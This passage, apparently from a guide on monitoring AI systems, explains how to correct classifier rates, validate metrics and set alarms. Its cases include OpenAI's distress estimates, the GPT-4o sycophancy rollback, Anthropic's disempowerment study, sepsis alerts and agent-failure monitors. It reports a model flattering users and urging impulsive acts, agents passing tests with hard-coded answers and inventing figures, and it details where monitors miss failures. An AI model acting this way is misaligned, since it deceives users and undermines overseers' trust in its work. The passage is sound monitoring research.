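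Checking the flags often takes less work. If reviewers read a random 400 of the 1,899 flagged conversations and find that 47 per cent are right, the rate of detected cases is 0.19 per cent × 0.47, or about 0.09 per cent. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90 per cent again gives an estimated true rate of 0.1 per cent, and sampling the flags adds a margin of error of only about 0.01 percentage points either way. The team has to repeat the reading each period, because the share of correct flags changes with the true rate.

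Sensitivity is still hard to measure. Only one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so reading a few hundred will almost certainly turn up none. A team can instead search a smaller pool, such as everything that a much looser filter flags, or rely on cases found in other ways, such as through complaints to customer support. Both methods tend to overestimate sensitivity because they miss the cases that are hardest to notice.

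How the team draws its test sample also affects the result. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a similar number of conversations from each class. Suppose reviewers read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations from the example. They would find about 95 true cases, all flagged, and 305 non-cases, of which 105 were flagged. Calculated directly from this sample, sensitivity is 100 per cent and specificity is 66 per cent, but both figures are wrong. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents about 9 in the traffic, and each unflagged one represents about 5,000. Weighting the conversations accordingly corrects the specificity to 99.9 per cent, but it can't correct the sensitivity because the sample contains no missed cases.

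### Correcting a rate with a small human-labelled sample

Much of the recent work on this problem comes from testing AI models, where a second model often grades the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that evaluators commonly report the raw share of answers that the grader marks correct. If the grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent, this share is too high when the true share is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above.

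Raw rates also understate real changes, even when the classifier hasn't changed. With the same classifier, a real rise of 10 percentage points appears as a rise of 6, because the raw rate moves by only 0.6 points (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each point of real change.

Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula and add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. In 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 graded items and 200 human labels, intervals computed from the raw share almost never contained the true value, while theirs did about 95 per cent of the time. They also give a rule for splitting the labels between cases and non-cases, which for the rare category above means labelling roughly 53 non-cases for every case.

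The corrected intervals can be wide. When Lee and colleagues estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven grading models they examined on that benchmark was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small model was accurate enough. If a category is common and the budget is limited, a team may do better to report the rate from a random sample that people have read, and use the classifier to find examples.

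Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the classifier's rate across all traffic and adds the average difference between the human and classifier labels in a random sample. If the classifier flags 12 per cent of all sessions, and in a random sample of 500 it flags 11 per cent while human reviewers flag 8 per cent, the estimate is 12 + (8 − 11) = 9 per cent. A refinement, PPI++, gives the classifier less weight when it is poor.

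These methods fail in different circumstances. If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and the true rate rises from 10 per cent in May to 30 per cent in June, the flagged rate rises from 18 to 34 per cent. A team that subtracts May's average difference of 8 points will report 26 per cent for June, which is too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 30 per cent because the classifier's error rates haven't changed. If the true rate instead stays at 10 per cent in June but specificity falls to 80 per cent, the flagged rate is 27 per cent, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with May's error rates gives 21 per cent, more than twice the true rate. A new random sample of June's sessions would fix both problems.

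### When the classifier or the monitored model changes

Classifier drift is a change in a classifier's error rates over time. The obvious cause is a new version of the classifier, which the team can test fairly easily by running it on conversations that people have already labelled and recalculating its sensitivity and specificity. For a rare category, the labelled set may be too small to show a difference, since a fall in specificity from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent means one extra false flag per 1,000 non-cases. The team can also run both versions on the same month of live traffic and read a sample of the conversations they classify differently. In the example above, the new version would flag about 1,000 more conversations per million, and a reviewer who read 50 of the extra ones would soon see that they were false alarms.

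A change in the monitored model can be just as damaging, and the old labelled set can't reveal it. A classifier that learned what over-agreement looks like in one model's replies may not recognise it in the replies of a successor with a different style. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far wrong this can go. He had two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answer biology questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, grade them. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

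| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Raw grades | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than no correction, and the resulting 95 per cent interval lay entirely below zero. Even the best method exaggerated the difference threefold. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this quantity, so it magnifies small errors when the quantity is close to zero.

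Biology was a bad case, and the errors were smaller in mathematics, where the grader treated the two models more evenly. Even there, the raw grades and the shared correction showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the classifier's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when these rates differ between models.

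A before-and-after chart around a release is this kind of comparison, because the two halves of the data come from different models. The classifier's error rates don't always differ between models. In the audit of recommenders, the grading model's bias was −4.1 points on items from a model made by the same company and −3.9 on items from the other three. But a team can only know whether the rates differ by labelling conversations from the new model. It should also avoid changing the classifier in the week of a release, or it won't be able to separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the new model.

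### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three rare and serious categories:

| Category | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, with possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.01%, same definition |
| Suicide | 0.15%, with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05%, with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent |
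| Emotional reliance | 0.15%, with signs of potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03%, same definition |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. With that many users, the first row represents about 560,000 people a week and each of the other two about 1.2 million. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so adding the three would count some people twice.

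The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the figure for users requires explicit signs of planning or intent, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the number of such messages per person. All of the figures describe what people typed, not diagnoses, and could include fiction or worry about a friend if the classifier fails to exclude them.

OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It says that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low rates, and that it tolerates some false positives to detect more real cases. The post gives no confidence intervals, sensitivity or specificity, and doesn't say whether OpenAI corrected the rates for false flags. Correction matters at such low rates because a classifier with 99.99 per cent specificity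 would flag 0.01 per cent of messages even if none came from a person with psychosis or mania.

Counting by user can magnify the problem. Suppose a user is counted after one flagged message, a typical user sends 100 messages a week, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. About 0.1 per cent of users with no symptoms would then be counted, which is more than OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may well use a stricter rule, but a reader can't judge the estimate without knowing the rule. Missed cases have the opposite effect, so the true figures could also be higher.

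The same post shows how much a result depends on who does the coding. OpenAI reports three measures of how often the updated GPT-5 gave an undesirable response in difficult mental health conversations. Its automated grader scored the new version as compliant in 92 per cent of test conversations and the previous one in 27 per cent, an 89 per cent fall in undesirable responses. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a fall of 65 per cent. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a fall of 39 per cent. The three figures come from different conversations, and the clinicians' figure uses a different baseline model, so they don't contradict each other, but each alone would give a very different impression. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

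The clinicians also disagreed with each other about whether a response was desirable, with pairs of ratings matching in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were. These figures measure agreement about the model's replies, so they aren't direct evidence of how reliably OpenAI identifies users in distress.

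OpenAI also cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with these. If a later post uses a new method and reports 0.10 per cent for psychosis and mania, readers cannot call it a rise unless they know what the old method would have found in the same week.

### Clio and the study of disempowerment

Reading private conversations is intrusive even when the purpose is safety. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns across millions of conversations without staff reading them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which reports what people search for in aggregate. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the tool's output, outlines the main stages:

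1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model describes each cluster.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

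Clustering can reveal patterns that nobody thought to include in a codebook, the predefined set of categories that a classifier counts. The third stage also removes any pattern that only a few people show.

Sharma and colleagues (two of the four are at Anthropic) used Clio to study whether conversations with Claude leave people less able to see and act for themselves. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measure the potential for distortion in each of these three areas. For example, they rate the potential for reality distortion as severe if Claude confirms a delusional belief, and the potential for action distortion as severe if the user hands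 Claude many decisions across different parts of life. They also rate four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment, dependency and treating the AI as an authority.

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user showed malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations (7.4 per cent) from "none" to "severe" on each measure.

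| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for value judgement or action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that reality distortion actually happened | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045–0.052%) |
| Signs that action distortion actually happened | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016–0.021%) |
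| Signs that value judgement distortion actually happened | None detected |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of traffic. A company-wide rate could therefore fall just because more programmers signed up.

Those narrow intervals account only for chance in which conversations were sampled, not for the classifier's mistakes. The checks for those mistakes were small. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the human rating exactly in 74 per cent of them and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe", although the headline rate depends on that boundary. With only one labeller, there is also no way to tell how often two people would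 agree.

The researchers drew the 50 conversations from those that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and deliberately included many that looked severe. This was a sensible way to see how Opus handles serious cases, but it gives little evidence of how often Opus calls an ordinary conversation severe. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations severe for reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to 0.7 per cent of the conversations that passed the screen, about 770 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and the real cases it found would amount to 0.025 per cent of the whole sample. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent.

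The screen causes errors in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it dropped about 12 per cent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any measure. The test compared one model with another, so that figure excludes any cases that both would miss. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as highly precise estimates.

Reading the clusters revealed a mistake that didn't show up in the accuracy figures. The authority classifier was supposed to find users who defer to the AI as a superior, but one of the larger groups it flagged was users who made the AI address them as "Master". A team could correct this by adding an exclusion to the codebook, but would then have to recalculate the results for earlier periods with the new version. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that cluster descriptions didn't always match the transcripts. This affects their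 estimates of how common each behaviour was, because they had Opus code the descriptions and then weighted the results by cluster size.

The researchers could see only what users typed in a single conversation. If a user sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it the next day, they would count that user only if he or she returned to the same conversation and said so. So the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. The zero for value judgements is particularly weak evidence, because they never found a real example to test that classifier on.

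They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June. Conversations with this potential also received more thumbs up than average, so a team that monitored only user ratings could have mistaken the increase for an improvement.

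Sharma and colleagues applied the same prompts to the whole period, which rules out a change of codebook as the cause of the rise. The rate also rose within the subjects where it was highest, so a shift between subjects can't explain all of the increase. The researchers suggest that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that different people were leaving ratings. For example, as models improved, fewer users may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would make sensitive conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

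The increase also came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although it was too gradual to be explained by the release alone. The classifier may have made different errors on the new models' replies, a problem Fiedler warns about. The published checks report accuracy for each measure but not for each version of Claude that users were talking to. Labelling a few hundred conversations from before and after the release would show whether a change in classifier error could explain much of the increase.

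## Testing whether a metric tracks real failure

Human labels can show that a classifier counts the right thing, but not that the thing matters. A team might count edits to unread files perfectly and still find that they hardly ever break anything. A metric's validity is the degree to which it tracks the failure or harm that people use it to indicate. Four tests can provide evidence of validity, and each leaves some doubts:

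| Test | What the team does | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an outcome | Experts check the results of a sample of sessions, and the team compares their findings with the metric | Sessions with worse values more often have worse results | Whether something else, such as harder tasks, causes both |
| Prediction of later failure | The team calculates the metric from early records, then waits for the result | The warning comes before the failure | Whether someone had already noticed the problem |
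| Response to a planted fault | The team deliberately causes the failure in a test system | The metric moves when this fault occurs | Whether natural failures look like the planted one |
| Stability | The team repeats the other tests with a different model, set of tools or group of users | The link isn't peculiar to one setting | Whether it will hold for the next model |

How much of this testing a team needs depends on what it wants to claim, so Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to settle the claim first. If the aim is to find cases of a coding agent deleting a database, a few confirmed incidents may be enough, and the evaluator should concentrate on not missing any. A team that wants to claim its agent is getting safer needs much stronger evidence, because it has to show that changes in the metric reflect changes in the danger.

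### Agreement with a measured outcome

Suppose a team picks 200 random sessions in which the agent edited a file it hadn't read and 200 in which it didn't. A month later, engineers check all the repairs and find 30 broken ones in the first group (15 per cent) and 12 in the second (6 per cent). The gap is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 15, so the metric probably separates riskier sessions from safer ones. The team should then check whether the gap remains among tasks of similar difficulty.

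If the metric and the recorded outcome disagree, the outcome may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in one benchmark, HCAST, that led to a 16 per cent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also describe agents that passed tests by returning hard-coded answers. It is worth reading a few sessions where the two measures conflict before discarding either measure.

GitHub tested several metrics in this way for Copilot, which in 2022 suggested code as a developer typed. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 replies with four weeks of usage data. Users rated 12 statements about productivity on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged each person's ratings.

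The acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepted, matched this average best. The correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so acceptance rate accounted for only about 6 per cent (0.24 squared) of the variation in ratings.

The researchers also measured how many accepted suggestions were still unchanged after periods of 30 seconds to ten minutes. All the survival measures correlated less well with the ratings, even though survival seems closer to real usefulness, since code that a developer deletes a minute later has wasted their time. Perhaps a suggestion can help even if the developer rewrites it, or perhaps accepting suggestions feels productive whether or not the code is good.

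The study can't settle this because it measured the outcome by asking developers for their opinion. Someone who likes Copilot may accept more suggestions and also give it higher ratings, even if it saves them no time. The analysis covers only 12 per cent of the people GitHub emailed, and they accepted slightly more suggestions than users in general.

The correlation also comes from comparing developers with each other, not one month with the next. Acceptance was higher in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, for example, so the overall rate could rise because more people were writing Python. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that acceptance rate is good enough for coarse monitoring and that finer questions need other methods. Even coarse comparisons between products are risky. Copilot's acceptance rate was 27 per cent and an earlier tool's was 10 per cent, a gap the researchers attribute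 to differences in the kinds of suggestion or in the user interface.

Later work measured output directly and found that developers' opinions were a poor guide to it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they estimated that AI had made them 20 per cent faster. A metric that agreed perfectly with their opinions would therefore have shown a speed-up when AI had slowed them down.

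METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the data unreliable. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI probably helped most.

Activity can also grow much faster than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A company that measured output by coding activity could therefore overstate the gain as much as sixfold. The extra code may be awaiting review, or few people may need it. In either case, a team should test its metric against the outcome closest to customer use that it can practically measure, preferring releases to lines of code and customer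 use to releases.

### When users preferred the worse model

A metric only weakly linked to the outcome is little help to a team, but one that improves as the system gets worse can lead the team to release the worse version. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

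The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Early on, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had run its usual checks before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

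OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and went ahead with the rollout, which finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A user told that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and regret it six months later, when the money is gone. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same immediate reaction more precisely. The ratings were also a weak check because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to train the model, and a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once it becomes a target.

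The ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can be valid for detecting wrong answers and still be misleading about flattery, so a team has to test a metric separately for each kind of failure. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, the conversations that worried the researchers also got more thumbs up than average.

OpenAI could have exposed the problem before launch by planting a fault. It could have instructed the old model to flatter people, then asked paid testers to rate both the flattering version and the normal one. If the flattering version had got better ratings, OpenAI would have known that good ratings were no evidence against sycophancy.

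It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because neither account reports how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and if testers had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one would have meant little. A company can check how well testers' doubts predict problems by having testers record a verdict before each launch and comparing those verdicts with what happens afterwards.

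OpenAI now considers the launch "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the worse model.

### Sepsis alerts that came after the doctors

A metric can also predict a failure accurately but too late to be useful. The best evidence comes from predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis.

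Studies of such models usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. If three sepsis patients score 9, 6 and 2 and three other patients score 5, 3 and 1, the sepsis patient has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank patients the wrong way round. The AUROC doesn't measure how many alerts are false, which depends on the score that triggers an alert and on how rare the condition is.

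Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off point, then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
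|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood during severe illness. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of stays, so the alerts the model gave before clinicians acted were about as accurate as picking patients at random.

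The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Earlier evaluations used data up to the time the patient met the criteria, so the scores they tested could still reflect doctors' suspicions.

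Leakage explains only part of the decline, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Between the last two cut-offs, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than that of Epic's model, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The study covered one hospital, but *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar timing problem in two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

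Epic released a second version in 2022, and it performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Still, at an alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged visits didn't involve sepsis.

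These hospitals were already using the alerts, which could also make the model look accurate. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. If an alert led a doctor to order both, it could help turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis and so appear correct. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis hadn't changed since the new model arrived, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

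A hospital can avoid the problem by running the model without showing anyone the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. With a definition of sepsis similar to Wong and colleagues', the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test. The AUROC therefore depends on which action counts as the first sign that doctors suspect sepsis. The lactate test was often the earliest sign in Kamran and colleagues' data, but doctors also order it for other reasons.

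The official time of onset can also make an alert seem earlier than it is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition that many models learn to predict. An alert 4 hours before official onset would then be 3 hours late. The clinicians read case summaries, so they may have suspected sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

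A model's measured performance also depends on how an evaluator combines repeated scores. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays in Boston. It first used one score per stay, which was the highest in the 8 hours before onset for sepsis patients and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for each true one. When it instead tested at each hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next 8 hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

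The gap arises partly because the per-stay method ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off earlier in their stay. Silencing alerts for 8 hours after each alarm, which hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUROC further to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed useful later alerts. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version, and tuning it to the local hospitals might have improved these results.

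Monitors for AI agents are prone to the same errors. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 failed coding sessions, but 60 of those flags come after the developer has pressed stop, it has given useful warning in only 20. To measure this, the team can cut each failed session at the first sign that someone had noticed the problem, such as an interruption, a rejected edit or an angry message, and test the monitor on what came before. The team should cut successful sessions at similar points. Otherwise, the monitor may appear to work only because it is given more of each successful session.

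Scoring each session by its highest step score can make a useless monitor look good if failed sessions are longer. A monitor that fires at random on 1 per cent of steps will flag about 63 per cent of 100-step sessions but about 18 per cent of 20-step ones. Comparing failed and successful sessions at the same step number removes this effect of session length.

### Planting faults

Planting a fault can separate cause from coincidence more easily than the tests so far, which compare things that happened by themselves. To test the metric for unread edits, the team could run the same 200 repair tasks twice on a test system, once normally and once with an instruction to edit without opening files first. The count of unread edits should rise if the logging and the definition work. The team should also check whether more of the repairs break. If the count rises but no more repairs break, the metric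 detects the behaviour correctly, but the behaviour may be harmless.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used planted faults to test a monitor for agents. The monitor learns only from healthy runs. At each step, it predicts what the next step's record will look like, including features of the text, the type of action, and any errors. It adds up how far the real steps depart from its predictions and raises an alarm when the total passes a set level.

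Dubey's main monitor was much better at detecting some faults than others. The table shows how widely its results varied across nine collections of runs, not all of which contained every fault:

| Planted fault | Share of affected runs detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100% |
| The agent drifts from its goal | 66–86% in four of the five collections with this fault |
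| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor does best when the agent's behaviour changes and worst when the agent carries on normally with bad information. A single average would have hidden this difference. Knowing this, Dubey added checks on the content of tool results, which roughly doubled detection of corrupted content, to just under 60 per cent.

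The monitor did poorly on natural failures. Dubey also ran 30 tasks without planting any failures, at a setting that makes a model's output more random, and 11 of them failed. In seven, the agent stopped without finishing. In three it made up a figure, and in one it mixed in information that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught only one of the three invented figures. Its AUROC for this set was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rate the failed runs as healthier than the successful ones. A simple check for a last step that was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven runs that had stopped early.

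Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, and a follow-up with 55 runs produced only two suspected cases of invented information, when the plan called for at least ten. Dubey therefore makes no claim about how well the monitor detects such cases. The result still shows why a team shouldn't assume that a monitor that catches planted faults will also catch real ones. People plant the faults they can think of, and those may be more obvious than real ones. One remedy is to plant faults copied from real incidents, using each incident's log as the script.

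### Moving a monitor to another model

Validation in one setting may not hold in another, even for the same software. Ziegler and colleagues cite a code-completion tool whose top five suggestions included the right one 90 per cent of the time in offline tests but 70 per cent in real use. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

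Dubey tested what happens when the monitored model changes. The study used 2,823 runs from three small open-weight models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs of one of the small models, Qwen2.5 7B, and then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and planted faults. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the monitor raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

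Recalibrating the monitor showed that Llama's failures were detectable, which the 0.527 result alone could not establish. The original monitor did poorly because it had learned what normal work looks like for Qwen, and most of Llama's normal work looked abnormal by that standard. This explanation is less certain for a smaller Qwen model, where the monitor also fell to chance but reached only 0.556 after recalibration.

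A monitor can also keep its ability to rank runs while its alarm stops working, so a team that checks only the AUROC could wrongly conclude that the monitor is ready for use. On 1,882 runs from another research project, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745. But at an alarm level meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8 per cent of failures, about as many as random flagging would catch. The monitor often had little time to catch a failure, since 61 per cent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error.

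Fixed rules based on the task seem to transfer better. One of Dubey's checks recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. On one set of runs, the check caught 60 per cent of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54 per cent and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the rules after looking at failures in that set, so the fairer test is on 120 new runs, where the check caught 54 per cent of failures, again with no false alarms.

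On Llama, the fixed rules caught all 110 failures without any changes. But there were only ten healthy Llama runs, and a check that wrongly flagged one healthy run in five would still pass all ten about 11 per cent of the time. Rules like these also work only where software can verify part of the answer, so they can check a sum but not the quality of a redesigned checkout page.

Dubey's paper is a single-author preprint. The tasks were fairly artificial, the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and most of the failures were planted. The paper is also inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, giving 770 in one place and all 2,823 in another. The drop from 0.885 to 0.527 is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a monitor would lose when moved from one current commercial model to another. But the drop happened because the monitor treated one model's habits as normal,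 and any monitor that learns from past runs could do the same.

A team should therefore repeat its validation whenever it changes the model, the tools or the settings. Recalibration takes fairly little effort because it needs only healthy runs, but someone has to confirm that the runs are healthy. If a new model is faulty from its first day and the team recalibrates on that day's traffic, the monitor will treat the fault as normal and won't raise an alarm. Before recalibrating, the team can have people check the results of a random sample of the new model's runs and exclude the failures. It can then plant the old faults in the new model to see whether the recalibrated monitor still detects them.

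## Setting a baseline and an alarm

A baseline is the level and normal variation of a metric during a period that the team takes as healthy. An alarm is a rule for deciding when a new value is too far from the baseline to be due to chance. If the system already had a fault during the baseline period, the alarm will stay silent while the fault continues and may go off when someone fixes it. The same problem occurs when a team recalibrates a monitor on a faulty model.

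### Choosing a healthy period

*Plotting basic control charts* (Mohammed, 2008) describes two phases of work that industry keeps separate. In the first, a team uses past data to check that the metric was stable and to estimate its normal level and spread. In the second, the team compares each new value with that estimate. A team that skips the first phase may set its control limits using data from a period when the metric was already unstable.

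The team should leave a day out of the baseline only if it knows what went wrong, such as a server outage. If it removes every day that looks too high, the remaining days will vary less than normal, and the alarm will go off too often. Charting software usually supports these choices. *Introducing qicharts2*, a guide to a free charting package for health-care analysts, covers excluding points, freezing the baseline and splitting a chart into periods.

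Most AI services also have a weekly cycle. Suppose 3 per cent of tool calls fail on weekdays and 2 per cent at weekends, when people bring simpler work. With equal traffic every day, the average is 2.7 per cent. A fault that raises Saturday's rate to 2.7 per cent would look normal against that average. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays solves this, but eight weeks of data contain only eight Saturdays, so the estimate of normal variation will be rough.

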